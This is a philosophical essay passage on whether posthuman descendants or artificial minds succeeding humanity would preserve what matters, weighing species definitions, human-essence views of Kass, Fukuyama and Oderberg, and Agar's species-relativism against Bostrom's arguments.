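# Whether Posthuman and Artificial Successors Would Preserve What Matters About Humanity

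## The question, the key terms and five imagined successors

A successor to humanity is any being, biological or artificial, that would inherit humanity's place in the world. Some possible successors are our descendants, changed so much by gene editing, drugs or implants that biologists might no longer class them as *Homo sapiens*. Others are artificial minds with no human parents. Philosophers disagree about whether a future belonging to such beings would be a loss, and much of the disagreement is about what would have to carry over from us to them. Proposed answers include membership in our species, some human essence, consciousness, and the structure of human desires.

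Schwitzgebel's *Introduction to Part One*, which opens a group of philosophical science-fiction stories, describes three attitudes to changing ourselves. A conservative would keep technology outside our bodies and minds. A moderate welcomes a longer life or a better memory, so long as we don't leave our "core humanity" behind. A liberal wonders what this core humanity is, and why we shouldn't leave it behind for something better. Whether a being is still biologically human turns out to be a poor test of the moderate's condition.

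### Posthumans and the species boundary

The word "posthuman" has several meanings. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (Bostrom, 2008) defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general central capacity far beyond the maximum any current human can reach without new technology. Bostrom names three general central capacities: healthspan, the capacity to stay fully healthy, active and productive; cognition, which includes memory, reasoning and the appreciation of music and humour; and emotion, the capacity to enjoy life and respond fittingly to events and other people. Emotion is the hardest to measure, because what counts as an improvement depends on one's view of good character.

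A being needs only one posthuman capacity to count as posthuman. Someone as fit at 170 as at 25 would qualify, even with an ordinary mind. Jeanne Calment lived to 122 but fell well short of this, because she had lost much of her vigour by then.

This definition does not concern ancestry or reproduction. The fit 170-year-old might well have children with an ordinary partner. Engineers might also rearrange the chromosomes of some group so that its members could have children only with one another, without changing their capacities. That group might be a new species with no posthuman members.

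Whether our descendants would be a new species may depend on the definition of a species. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* counts more than twenty. The obituary *On the Importance of Being Ernst Mayr* says that by far the most widely used is the interbreeding definition, which Mayr developed with Theodosius Dobzhansky. It groups populations whose members can produce fertile offspring with each other but not with outsiders. Horses and donkeys are separate species under this definition because their offspring, mules, are sterile. Our descendants would be a new species when they could no longer have fertile children with people like us.

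That need not happen on any particular day. In a ring species, neighbouring populations around a geographic ring can interbreed, but populations at distant points on the ring cannot. Similarly, every generation in a line of descent could be able to breed with the one before it, even though the last could not breed with the first. The interbreeding definition also doesn't apply to organisms that reproduce asexually, so descendants who reproduced only by cloning would not belong to any species under it.

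Lineage definitions start from descent instead. De Queiroz (2005), in *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences*, argues that all the rival definitions treat a species as a separately evolving segment of a lineage, and that facts about interbreeding are only evidence of where one segment ends. On this view, our descendants would stop being *Homo sapiens* once they were evolving as a separate lineage. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, deciding when one lineage has become two seems to require the same criteria that de Queiroz treats only as evidence.

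What a lineage definition does make clear is how little resemblance matters. A boy's best friend may look exactly like him and still not be his brother. In the same way an artificial mind with all our memories and hopes would fall outside the species, while a descendant who had lost the power of reason could still be inside it. (A minority of philosophers do defend species essences, but the usual view in biology is that no trait is essential to being human.)

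Shea (2016), in *Not So Human, After All?*, applies these definitions to the engineered humans of the *Red Rising* novels, where genetic engineering has split humanity into castes, including the ruling Golds and the Reds, who work as miners. Golds and Reds can't have children without help, so the interbreeding definition suggests they are two species, although one character is the child of such a couple. A definition by shared ancestry gives one species or two, depending on which ancestor one starts from, and the answer is even less clear if engineers borrow genes from another caste or from a fish. A definition by ecological niche favours two species, but it could also classify any Reds who go to mine a moon with weaker gravity as a new species.

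Shea concludes that there may be no single correct answer, and that we don't need one to resolve the moral dispute. Even if Golds were a separate species, it would still be wrong for them to enslave Reds, because Reds have interests of their own. This argument concerns how to treat beings who already exist. Whether it would be a loss if they took our place is a separate question, but it is hard to see how a fact about fertility could settle that either.

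### Would they be us, good for us, or good at all?

People who say that posthumans would be a loss may have different objections in mind. Some are practical, such as that the technology might not work, might cost too much or might tear societies apart. Bostrom sets these aside to ask about value, and it is useful to do the same here. Three questions remain: whether successors would be us, whether their existence would be good for us, and whether it would be good at all.

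Bostrom separates the first two with a story about Joe Bloggs and Joseph Haydn. Bloggs may agree that Haydn had the better life. It doesn't follow that becoming Haydn would be good for Bloggs, who would lose his memories, goals and personality and presumably stop existing. Bostrom thinks becoming posthuman could be much gentler. The change could be gradual and freely chosen, adding new capacities while preserving old memories and friendships. A standard of identity too strict to let anyone survive such a change would probably also imply that no child survives growing up, and nobody thinks growing up is bad for the child.

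That reply works for a person who changes within one life. It is less relevant to distant generations, because nobody alive today will be the same person as someone born a thousand years from now, posthuman or not. So if a future of successors would be a loss, the reason can't simply be that they aren't us, since that is also true of ordinary great-great-grandchildren.

Successors could be good or bad for us without being us. They might cure our diseases or complete work we care about, or they might push us aside. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2003) adds that people value things other than themselves, and that someone might be satisfied if only parts of them survive and flourish. A change can also be bad for a person because it breaks a commitment. For example, if Bloggs is devoted to Mrs Bloggs, and one of her deepest wishes is that he not become posthuman, becoming posthuman may be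 bad for him however much he would enjoy it.

Someone with no stake in the outcome could ask whether it would be good for the successors to exist at all. Bostrom allows that we might favour posthuman future people over human ones simply because their lives would be more worthwhile. But in the same essay he considers a case in which someone painlessly kills all six billion people then living and replaces them with six billion very similar ones, and he rejects the swap outright because human beings are not disposable. The newcomers' lives are just as good as the lives they replace, so the wrong must lie in the killing, not in any defect of the newcomers. To judge successors on their own merits, it helps to imagine that they arrive peacefully, as the last humans die of old age.

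### Wanting, enjoying, and wanting to want

Much of the later argument is about preferences. In *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, an online question-and-answer session, Pearce uses the phrase "preference architecture" for something that a change of mood could leave intact. Here, it means what a being wants, how strongly it wants each thing, and what it wants itself to want.

Suppose a smoker called Anna wants a cigarette but wants even more to be healthy. She also wishes she didn't want cigarettes. Her desires for the cigarette and for health are first-order preferences, because they are about things other than her own preferences. Her wish not to want cigarettes is a higher-order preference, because it is about what she prefers.

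The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew this distinction in 1971 with the example of an unwilling addict. Such an addict, he writes in a passage quoted in Pomona College course notes, can meaningfully describe the craving as "a force other than his own". Frankfurt contrasts the addict with the wanton, who may have conflicting desires but has no preference about which one to act on.

Suppose doctors offer Anna three treatments. The first removes her craving, which changes her first-order preferences in the way she wants. The second lifts her mood and leaves all three of her wants unchanged. The third deletes her wish to stop wanting cigarettes, so she goes on smoking with less regret. The first and third would both reduce her inner conflict, and an observer who measured only that might score them alike, but only the first makes the change she wanted.

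A preference also differs from the pleasure of satisfying it. If Anna's lungs recover and nobody tells her, she has what she wanted but feels no pleasure about it. She would feel that pleasure if a clinic mistakenly told her they had recovered, even though her preference was still unsatisfied. *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2020) gives the example of wanting to have climbed Everest, a desire that merely believing you had climbed it would not satisfy.

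### Three theories of well-being

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean what is good for someone in itself, not as a means to something else. They usually sort theories of well-being into three families.

Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain in it. It appeals to people because it seems that something you never feel can hardly benefit you. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would simulate any experiences you liked for the rest of your life. Most people recoil from plugging in, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* warns against dismissing hedonism for that reason alone.

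Desire-satisfaction theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that a person actually gets what they want. Derek Parfit challenged the simplest version by imagining a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving for itself every morning. Addicts would satisfy more desires than other people without living better, so many desire theorists count only some desires, such as those about one's life as a whole or those one would have if fully informed.

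According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, make a person's life better even if the person neither enjoys nor wants them. Defenders of these theories need to explain why something belongs on the list. Some of them, called perfectionists, say that these things perfect human nature, but this leaves it unclear what would be good for a being with a different nature.

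The Happier Lives Institute observes that the theories rarely conflict in ordinary life. Someone who is happy, successful, wise and loved is doing well according to all of them. Imagined successors are useful partly because they can have some of these goods without the others.

### Five successors

The enhanced descendants live for centuries, think far better than we do, and can't have children with present-day humans. Like us, they want love, children, good company and success at difficult work. Bostrom sketches such a life, in which a 170-year-old invents new forms of art and listens to music that is "to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak".

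The elated descendants have our preferences and a much better mood. Pearce puts the human range of feeling, very roughly, at -10 to +10, with most people usually near zero, and imagines a civilisation that lives between +70 and +100. Bad news still lowers these descendants' mood, perhaps from 90 to 75, so their feelings still track how well things are going. In this scenario, the genetic changes affect only mood, and the descendants could still have children with us. For now, we also assume that such a large lift in mood would leave their preferences unchanged, though this is open to dispute.

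The alien AIs are conscious and have rich inner lives, but their aims are foreign to ours, and we would not see the point of most of what they care about. Unlike "paperclippers", the imagined machines that care only about making paperclips, they have many projects and attachments to one another, and they feel it when something they value fails.

The wireheads are biologically human. Electrodes directly stimulate their brains' reward system, and machines feed them and produce the next generation. Their bliss never varies, whatever happens around them, and they want nothing, except perhaps for it to continue. The extreme version is hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible and nothing else. Schwitzgebel describes turning the Solar System into it, and guesses that a small but real minority of readers would welcome the idea. Pearce wants a far happier world, but rejects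 uniform bliss in favour of moods that still respond to events.

The unconscious AIs do science, run industries and settle other planets very efficiently, but they have no experiences. Whether they have preferences depends on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences distinguishes a mentalist view, on which preferences are states of mind and machines without minds have none, from a functionalist view, on which a preference is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour. On the functionalist view, an unconscious AI could have preferences, conceivably even copies of ours.

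By stipulation, some of these AIs are conscious and others are not. Pearce holds that classical digital computers can never have unified minds like ours, and calls such machines "digital zombies". If he is right, alien AIs could exist only on another kind of hardware.

| Successor | Still *Homo sapiens*? | Keeps our preferences? | Conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced descendants | No by interbreeding; arguable by lineage | Yes | Yes |
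| Elated descendants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alien AIs | No | No | Yes |
| Wireheads | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unconscious AIs | No | Only in the functionalist sense, if at all | No |

The wireheads pass the species test, but the enhanced descendants fail its most common version, so anyone who prefers the enhanced descendants as successors must be judging by something other than species. The elated descendants and the wireheads are both human and blissful, so a preference between them must depend on what the wireheads no longer want or on their loss of contact with the world. For someone who thinks consciousness is what matters, the most informative comparison is between the two kinds of AI.

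## The view that humanity has an essence that successors would lose

People who fear a posthuman future usually worry less about whether our successors belong to our species than about losing the nature that makes us human. Philosophers call a property essential to a kind if nothing can belong to the kind without it. If humanity has a valuable essence, successors who lacked it would be missing something valuable, however clever or happy they were.

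Two American critics of human enhancement, Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, think technology could make us lose our nature. The philosopher David Oderberg also believes in a human essence, but he thinks no amount of enhancement could remove it.

### A nature that is given and good

Kass (2003), in *Ageless Bodies, Happy Souls*, starts from the philosopher Michael Sandel's suggestion that people who want to redesign themselves fail to appreciate their talents as gifts. Kass thinks this is a fair criticism of their attitude, but that it can't tell us what to leave alone, because nature's gifts include smallpox, malaria and Alzheimer's disease. He therefore adds another sense of "given", meaning fixed or specified, as in a mathematical proof. In this sense, every creature is given the nature of its species. Kass says that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and thinks that trying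 to turn him into more than a man might do so too.

Kass accepts that a given nature deserves protection only if it is also good, so he has to show what is good about ours. Much of his answer concerns aging and death. He asks us to imagine that everybody kept the body of a 30-year-old until the end. People would live like light bulbs, burning at full brightness until they went out without warning. No son would surpass his father in strength, and the old would have little reason to make way for the young. Kass thinks that seriousness, a taste for beauty, the possibility of virtue and the ties between parents and children all depend on our knowing that we age and die. He also thinks that desire comes from lacking something, and that someone who can't grieve has not loved.

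Kass also worries about how the changes come about. When people become braver by facing what frightens them, they can see how the practice led to the courage. A drug works on them without their doing anything or understanding why they feel different. Kass asks whether he would know physics if a chip in his brain downloaded a physics textbook. He follows Aristotle in thinking that a flourishing life consists of activity, so a being could have every human achievement on its record and still not be flourishing. He doesn't object to artificial means as such. People have used them since they first sewed clothes, and he sees nothing wrong with a drug that steadies a surgeon's hand.

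### Factor X

Fukuyama, a political scientist who served on the bioethics council that Kass chaired, begins with equality in *Transhumanism* (2004). He asks what rights enhanced creatures would claim, and what rights they would have compared with the people left behind. Women and black people did not count as equals in the America of 1776. Fukuyama argues that societies came to include them by drawing a "red line" around the human being, based on the belief that we share an essence that matters more than our differences.

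In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), Francis Fukuyama calls this essence Factor X. It is what remains of a person when we set aside accidental characteristics such as race, sex, culture, talent and wealth. In passages that appear in Joseph Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*, Fukuyama says Factor X is reason, moral choice, language, emotion, consciousness and more "coming together in a human whole", rather than any one of these alone. He says every member of the species has a genetic endowment that allows them to become such a whole. He gives emotion a special place because he thinks our fears, wants and aversions give us our purposes and so are the source of human values.

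*The Body Shop*, The Nation's review of the book, quotes his fear that we could cross into posthuman history without noticing, because we had lost sight of what the human essence was. Kass similarly fears that once we regard our altered nature as normal, we will have forgotten what we gave up.

The argument from equality is about enhanced and unenhanced people living side by side, so it doesn't apply to successors who arrive peacefully as the last humans die of old age. In an interview, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, Walker raised a related case, suggesting to Fukuyama that upgrading everyone at once would be less bad. Fukuyama answered that there were several dangers, and that unanticipated consequences were among the most serious, since evolution had shaped our emotional make-up over hundreds of thousands of years. That is a good reason for caution, but a practical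 one. If well-made successors would still be a loss, it must be because Factor X is valuable in itself and they would lack it.

### Oderberg's rational animals

*Could There Be A Superhuman Species?* (Oderberg, 2014) returns to Aristotle's definition of a human being as a rational animal. An animal has a living body that feeds, maintains itself and senses its surroundings. A rational animal can also form general concepts and reason with them. Oderberg thinks this ability explains much else about us, including language, morality and plans for life.

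The shape of the body is not part of the definition. Oderberg imagines Glog, a creature with three heads full of liquid hydrogen, seventeen sense organs and twelve tentacles, which feeds on helium and speaks in microwave pulses. Glog has a life plan, worries about its mortality and would wonder what we are like. With the right equipment we could talk to it. Oderberg concludes that Glog is human, though of a different variety from us, much as a Great Dane and a Chihuahua are different varieties of dog.

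If Glog is human, then descendants engineered from human material surely are. Oderberg also argues more generally that a superhuman would have only more rationality (it might know more) or more animality (it might be stronger or live longer). Differences of degree never turn one species into another, so the superhuman would still be a rational animal, and therefore human. A superior being of a different kind would have to be an angel or a god, which engineers can't make.

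If Oderberg is right, the human essence would not be lost when enhanced descendants take over, because they would have it. Oderberg still fears that they would treat us badly, and expects the conflict to be more traumatic because it would be a civil war.

Oderberg's list of possible superior beings may be too short. Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, imagines descendants whose linked minds think together in a rich, non-linguistic format. They no longer need language, and eventually they can't form a belief that a sentence could express. They have bodies, so they aren't angels, and they don't have more of our kind of rationality, since they have lost a central part of it and gained something else. Oderberg doubts that anything without concepts and language could count as rational. If he is right, a superior embodied being that isn't a rational animal would be possible, unless he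 can show that such minds could never be better than ours.

### Why biologists doubt that there is an essence

The best-known biological objection comes from the philosopher of biology David Hull, in *On Human Nature* (1986). Natural selection requires differences between organisms, so variation is normal in any species that evolves. We should therefore not expect a trait that every human has and no other animal has. Every living human has a heart, but so do many other animals. Language looks more distinctive, but some people never acquire it.

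Hull argues that such a trait, if we did find one, would be largely an accident of the moment. Future humans could lose it, or another species could evolve it, without anything going wrong biologically. An ethics based on the trait would therefore depend on chance.

Hull's view of species makes the problem worse. *David Hull's philosophy* recounts that he and Michael Ghiselin argued that species are historical individuals, not classes. Gold is a class, so any atom with 79 protons belongs to it, wherever the atom came from. A species is more like the Roman Empire, a particular thing with a beginning, a history and an end. Organisms belong to a species by descent, not resemblance, as they do on the lineage definitions.

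Hull also asked why we must be essentially the same to have human rights. Fukuyama's answer is that rights which rest only on law or custom could never be universal, so we need natural rights and a common nature to support them. That may explain why we would like there to be a Factor X, but it is hardly evidence that there is one.

An essentialist can accept part of Hull's argument and keep a more modest idea of human nature. Machery, in *Plea for human nature*, argues that at least one important notion of human nature is compatible with evolutionary biology. He defines it as the traits that humans tend to have because of the evolution of their species. This definition allows for exceptions and seems sufficient for a psychologist studying what people are like, but it is much less useful to Fukuyama, who needs something that every person shares. His appeal to genetic endowment covers babies,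 who can't yet reason but will, but not children whose genes prevent them from ever developing some of the qualities in the bundle, and nobody thinks those children lie outside the red line.

Oderberg argues that ancestry is the wrong way to classify things. Physicists can say roughly when hydrogen first formed, but they classify it by its structure and behaviour, and he sees no reason to treat animals differently. If two horses turned out to share almost none of their genes but were alike in structure and function, he would still put them in one species. This is a fair challenge to lineage definitions, although biologists could reply that organisms inherit their traits from ancestors and hydrogen atoms don't.

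Oderberg's kind and Hull's species are different groups, since Glog belongs to only one of them. "Human" can name a kind with an essence if we use the word as Oderberg does, but that essence isn't specific to *Homo sapiens*.

### Why natural traits need not be good

Fukuyama himself raises the moral objection in *Our Posthuman Future*. Evolution produced our emotional responses by accident, so why must we keep them in order to have dignity? The philosopher Allen Buchanan similarly argues that human nature contains bad traits as well as good ones, and that we already judge it by a conception of the good. If so, we could change our nature without losing our ability to tell good from bad. Nick Bostrom has likewise replied to Kass that our species' nature is also a source of murder, torture and racism.

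Kass would agree with much of this, since he has said that the given must also be good. But this concession weakens his position. If he defends parental love because it is good and fights malaria because it is bad, then he is sorting what is given by whether it is good, and he could sort the traits of an alien species in the same way.

Fukuyama tries to connect nature and value more closely. Following Alasdair MacIntyre, he argues that wanting, needing and being happy link facts about a creature to claims about what it ought to have, and that we then decide through philosophical discussion which wants should count. He is surely right that what is good for a creature depends partly on what it is like. But then different things would be good for posthumans with different needs, and we would need a further argument to show that their lives were worse than ours.

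Fukuyama's argument from dignity faces a similar difficulty. Bostrom (2004), in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, finds three assumptions in it: that there is a unique human essence, that only beings with this essence have intrinsic value and deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it. Bostrom suggests that essence could be a defensible basis for moral status if it meant something as broad as the capacity for moral agency. But longer lives and better memories wouldn't take that capacity away. Fukuyama needs a narrower idea of the essence to conclude that enhancement destroys it, and it is less clear why everything of value should depend on an essence defined that narrowly.

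People also use "dignity" for a quality that some have more of than others, as when someone bears a misfortune with dignity. Bostrom (2008), in *Dignity and Enhancement*, treats this as a kind of excellence that beings outside the human realm could have too, so a posthuman might have more of it than we do. The New Atlantis' *Commentary on Bostrom* objects that Aurel Kolnai, the philosopher whose account of dignity is at issue, thought self-creation would crowd this quality out. The worry has some force against people who keep remaking themselves to suit their wishes, but less against their great-grandchildren, who would be born with an enhanced nature and have no more say in it than we had in ours.

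Roden reports that Buchanan also warns enthusiasts that enhancing a capacity makes it work more effectively but does not necessarily improve its owner's life. A stronger memory might make life worse for someone with terrible things to remember.

### Posthumans without an essence

Roden thinks we can define posthumans without saying what humans essentially are. He begins with what he calls the Wide Human, a planet-wide network of people and their languages, tools, institutions and domestic animals. Even toothbrushes belong to this network, since they contribute to it and depend on it. People depend on it too. Hardly anyone, for instance, could do long division without a numeral system that others had invented.

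Under Roden's disconnection thesis, a being becomes posthuman when technical alteration allows it to leave this network and keep going on its own. Its descendants are posthuman too, whether they are born, manufactured or produced by some mixture of the two. Present AI systems have not disconnected, because people have to build, maintain and power them.

On this definition, Bostrom's fit 170-year-old would not be posthuman while still living among us. The Borg of *Star Trek*, whose drones have lost their capacity for personal reflection, would probably count as posthuman for Roden, though few people would consider them better than humans. He wants the definition to leave open whether posthumans are better or worse than we are.

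It also leaves open what they would value. We know only that disconnected beings would have some technical origin and could manage without us, and many different technologies might produce them. Roden argues that we can't be sure which technologies are feasible until somebody builds a working prototype. Even then, the morally important features might emerge only as the process continued. He compares us to people in the nineteenth century who saw Boole and Frege working on formal logic but could not have foreseen the effects of computer programming.

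This is a reason to distrust confident descriptions of posthuman values, including optimistic ones, but not to think that we could never understand those values. Roden denies that posthumans would be unintelligible to us in principle, because that would require a fixed limit on human understanding, which is another kind of human essence. Wennemann (2016), in *The Concept of the Posthuman*, is less confident. He reads Roden's later book *Posthuman Life* as an attempt to conceive of something utterly alien, and asks whether we would recognise a posthuman person as a person if none of our categories fitted.

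Roden argues that we have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them, because we have a duty to evaluate what our technology might lead to and can't evaluate posthumans until there are some. This seems too quick. I might have a strong interest in knowing whether a mushroom is poisonous, but it doesn't follow that I should eat it, and a disconnection might be much harder to undo than eating a mushroom. Roden replies that a precautionary rule strict enough to forbid every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid almost everything, including giving technology up. That shows that some risks are unavoidable, but not that making or becoming posthumans is a risk worth taking.

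His scepticism is also strongest about posthumans we know nothing about except that they have disconnected. If someone proposes a particular successor and describes what it would feel and want, we can start to judge it now.

### Enhanced descendants and alien AIs

The enhanced descendants reason, speak, love, grieve and want children. Whether they have Factor X depends on which part of Fukuyama's account we stress. They have all the qualities he lists, but perhaps not the human genetic endowment that he thinks produces them. He has no reason to count these descendants as a loss unless the endowment matters in its own right, in which case he needs to explain why it would be worse to love one's children with the help of different genes.

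Kass would say that such long lives must lack some of our goods. But the enhanced descendants eventually die, so they still have to choose what to do with their time. The disagreement is then a psychological one, about whether people with centuries ahead of them would become less serious or lose interest in having children. Birth rates have fallen as lives have lengthened, which fits his prediction, although people have many other reasons for having smaller families. If he is right, we could regret the loss of seriousness and of children without appealing to a human essence.

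Essentialists disagree about the alien AIs, which are conscious but have aims foreign to ours. In 2002 Fukuyama thought that machines might come close to human intelligence, but he couldn't see how they would acquire human emotions. In Walker's interview he still treats inner feeling as crucial, and borrows the writer Robert Wright's example of a robot with a heat sensor that could pull its hand out of a flame without feeling pain. He has no idea how we could check whether a machine feels anything. The alien AIs are stipulated to have feelings, but not the human range of feelings, so presumably they lack Factor X.

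Oderberg might welcome them. He argues that if a person's mind could really move into a machine, she would need a body that could sense and act, and she would still be one of us. An alien AI that could reason and plan, and had a suitable body, seems a lot like Glog. But Kass would probably see very little of our nature in it, since it was never born, had no childhood and need not grow old.

Three believers in a human nature would probably disagree about whether the same successor has what matters. To settle this, they would have to argue about whether reason, mortality or a particular range of emotions is valuable, and why, rather than study the word "human" further. Roden notes that an essence would give us a method for judging posthumans, because we could ask which essential property each kind had lost and how bad that loss was. But the method works equally well with a list of things we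 value. If a successor couldn't deliberate or make its own choices, we could object to that whether or not deliberation was essential to being human.

A list might miss how its items depend on one another. Fukuyama insists that Factor X is a whole, and Kass that we can't have love without the capacity for grief. They could be right that some of our good traits can't be separated from other traits, good or bad, in which case an engineer who removed one bad trait might destroy several good ones. This seems to me the best part of the essentialist case, but each connection needs its own evidence. Some may hold for any mind that loves anything, human or not. Others may come from the way evolution happened to build our brains, and a different mind could have the good without the bad.

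None of this rules out a special concern for human ways of living. Some goods may be valuable only to humans, as Nicholas Agar's species-relativism holds, or it may be permissible to favour human nature simply because it is ours. Either view would need only Machery's looser notion of human nature, which allows exceptions.

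## The view that some human goods are valuable only to humans

Nicholas Agar, a philosopher from New Zealand, is a more surprising opponent of posthumanity than Kass or Fukuyama, because his *Liberal Eugenics* (2004) defended parents who use technology to enhance their children, as long as the changes enrich the children's life plans instead of restricting them. But in *Humanity's End* (2010), he argued that we should reject changes that would take us far beyond human limits. His argument allows that posthuman lives might be excellent for posthumans, because they might still lack much of what makes life worth living for us.

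This view rests on what Agar calls species-relativism, the idea that members of one species may rightly value experiences and ways of living that have no value for members of another. Chimpanzees pick lice out of each other's hair, and Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, remarks that few humans take great joy in doing so. Neither species is mistaken. If we differ from posthumans in a similar way, a world containing only posthumans might have lost the things we rightly care about, however much its inhabitants liked it.

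### Agar's argument

Agar leaves some steps unstated. The following version is close to the one in Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011), which supplies the fourth step:

1. Radical enhancement is likely to produce beings who don't belong to the human species.
2. Some experiences and ways of living have value only for members of a particular species.
3. So radical enhancement may produce beings whose lives lack value by human standards.
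4. Humans should promote or honour their own values, and should avoid policies that may fail to do so.
5. So humans have reason to reject radical enhancement.

Radical enhancement means raising important abilities far beyond what is now possible for humans. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, lists Agar's benchmarks as Albert Einstein's intellect, Usain Bolt's speed and Jeanne Calment's lifespan. Agar does not object to moderate enhancement, which stays within or close to those limits. A genetic change that let an ordinary person run like an elite athlete would be moderate.

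Agar relies on the interbreeding definition of a species for the first premise. He thinks there is a good chance that radically enhanced people would stop having children with everyone else, mostly because they wouldn't want to.

The second premise allows that species share some values, and pain is probably bad for any creature that feels it. But the premise raises a question that cultural relativists also face: if posthuman life would look good to us once we were posthuman, why not adopt that point of view? Agar answers that species boundaries are more likely to matter morally than cultural ones. Philosophical Disquisitions raises the concern that this makes the argument depend heavily on the species boundary.

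The fourth premise is precautionary. Agar wants defenders of radical enhancement to show that we can avoid the bad outcomes, rather than critics to show that those outcomes are likely. Philosophical Disquisitions, following the philosopher Neil Manson, points out that a precautionary principle is only a template, so Agar still has to say how bad an outcome must be, how strong the evidence must be that enhancement would cause it, and what we should do in response.

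In *Humanity's End*, Agar describes several goods that he thinks we would lose through radical enhancement. It might cut us off from the experiences and commitments that make us who we are, and cut parents off from children who had become far cleverer than they were. We might also lose our connection to great athletes, because we would rather watch humans reach the limits of human ability than watch enhanced runners go far beyond them.

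Most of these are losses to people who live through the change. If successors arrive peacefully as the last humans die of old age, no parents will be left to feel like strangers to their children. Agar's remaining argument is that goods of the kind we value would no longer exist, and that their replacements might not make up for this by our standards.

### Two ways to measure an enhancement

Agar's second book on the subject, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), distinguishes two ideals. Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Objective and Anthropocentric Ideals of Enhancement* (2014) describes them as two views of how a capacity's size relates to its value for the person who has it. On the objective ideal, more of the capacity is never worse, though the gains may shrink, so that a first extra 400 years of life is worth more than a second. On the anthropocentric, or human-centred, ideal, more is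 sometimes worse. An extra 100 IQ points might improve your life, while an extra 500 might make it worse. Agar thinks both ideals are legitimate measures, and that we have to check each capacity separately to see whether its human-centred value ever falls as the capacity grows.

Agar explains why it might fall with a distinction borrowed from Alasdair MacIntyre. Chess can bring external goods, such as prize money, which you could also get in other ways. It also has internal goods, such as working out an endgame, which come only from playing. A stronger capacity usually helps us get external goods, but it may change an activity so much that the internal ones disappear.

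Agar's example is Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. It had 700,000 games in its memory and could evaluate 200 million positions a second. Someone with all this on a chip in her brain could play Deep Blue on equal terms, but she would miss what Kasparov experienced as he developed his talent over many years. Agar thinks chess would lose its point if every player had the chip.

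The reviewer of *Truly Human Enhancement* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews disagrees, arguing that there would still be room for ingenuity unless the chip contained every possible game, and that people too brilliant for our problems could presumably find harder ones. This is a good reason to expect that posthumans would have absorbing games, but it doesn't show that someone who loves chess as humans play it would accept those games as a replacement, even if they were harder.

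Philosophical Disquisitions also objects that someone who accepts the objective ideal can care about internal goods too, and may think that each increase in ability opens up activities with better internal goods than the last. So Agar can't defend the human-centred ideal just by pointing out that internal goods exist. He has to say that the goods available at human levels of ability matter more to humans than those available at higher levels, which leads back to species-relativism.

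### How a life we can't imagine could already be a value for us

Bostrom agrees that we may judge posthuman life by our own values, but he thinks those values can extend beyond our abilities. He draws on a theory that the American philosopher David Lewis first published in 1989. In *Dispositional theories of value*, Lewis (1999) says that our values are exactly the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Bostrom takes valuing something to mean wanting to want it. Conditions are ideal when you are perfectly acquainted with the thing and thinking about it as clearly as possible.

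A thing can have a disposition that never shows itself. A sugar lump in a dry bowl is soluble now, even if nobody ever drops it into water. Similarly, something can be a value for you now even if you have never become acquainted with it and so have never wanted it.

Bostrom argues that some ways of living that we can't experience or fully understand with our present senses and intellects may already be values for us. If we were perfectly acquainted with them, we might want to want some of them, and that existing disposition would make them values for us now. We could then explore posthuman life without giving up human values for foreign ones.

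Suppose a composer writes a piece lasting thirty hours. A melody returns in the final hour, and it moves only listeners who can compare it with each of the 400 earlier variations. Maria loves music but has an ordinary memory. She hears some pleasant passages and a lot of aimless ones, and she has no wish to become someone who enjoys the piece. To find out whether the piece is a value for her, we imagine her with a memory large enough to hold all thirty hours, and otherwise as much like herself as possible. The music is one of her values today if she would then want to want it, perhaps because it has more of what she already loves in Bach's fugues, but not if it would bore her.

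But suppose the procedure that enlarges her memory also gives her a new taste, and she now loves the piece for a quality the old Maria would not have enjoyed, however well she remembered it. Her enthusiasm then reflects a newly acquired disposition. She might praise the music in the same words in both cases, so we can't tell from her praise alone whether the music was a value for her all along.

Bostrom's argument shows only that there could be posthuman values of this kind. *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* gives some reasons to expect them. People with great musical talent seem at least as eager to improve as people with less. Bostrom guesses that this would be true even in solitary confinement, where they could gain no money or fame. It would be strange if greater ability were rewarding in itself up to the present human maximum but not beyond it. Bostrom says this rests on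 anecdote and personal observation, and people who knew more about an enhancement might stop wanting it.

Bostrom also compares us to a tribe that has always lived in a narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge and sees plains, lakes and forests beyond it. It would be surprising if everything of value were in the valley, and Bostrom thinks it would be equally surprising if the best possible lives all fell within human limits. This seems right, but the number of possible posthuman lives is a reason to expect some terrible ones as well as some wonderful ones, and we can't tell from it which we would get.

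Bostrom discusses an objection, similar to species-relativism, that it wouldn't be good for a clover to turn into a rhododendron because what is good for a clover is to thrive as a clover. He replies that a plant "needs" water only in the sense that a clock needs winding, whereas people have interests of their own and can take an interest in becoming different. Our reason to sleep is not a reason to refuse to become beings who don't need sleep.

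Some interests are less like the interest in sleep, because people want to keep them. A father who loves his children usually wants to go on loving them, and would not be satisfied by a change that removed both the love and the wish to act on it. Bostrom accepts that people can have interests of this kind, and that becoming posthuman might therefore be bad for some people. But he doubts that human nature gives all of us an interest that rules out becoming posthuman.

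### The exchange in the Hastings Center Report

Agar and his opponents had already argued about this in 2007, in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*. Agar wrote that we can't deny posthumans moral status, but that valuing humanness is a "local" matter which gives our lives meaning. He also noted that dogs have a far better sense of smell than we do, and we don't conclude that we should adopt their values. He asked why we should adopt the values of posthumans because they have better senses or intellects.

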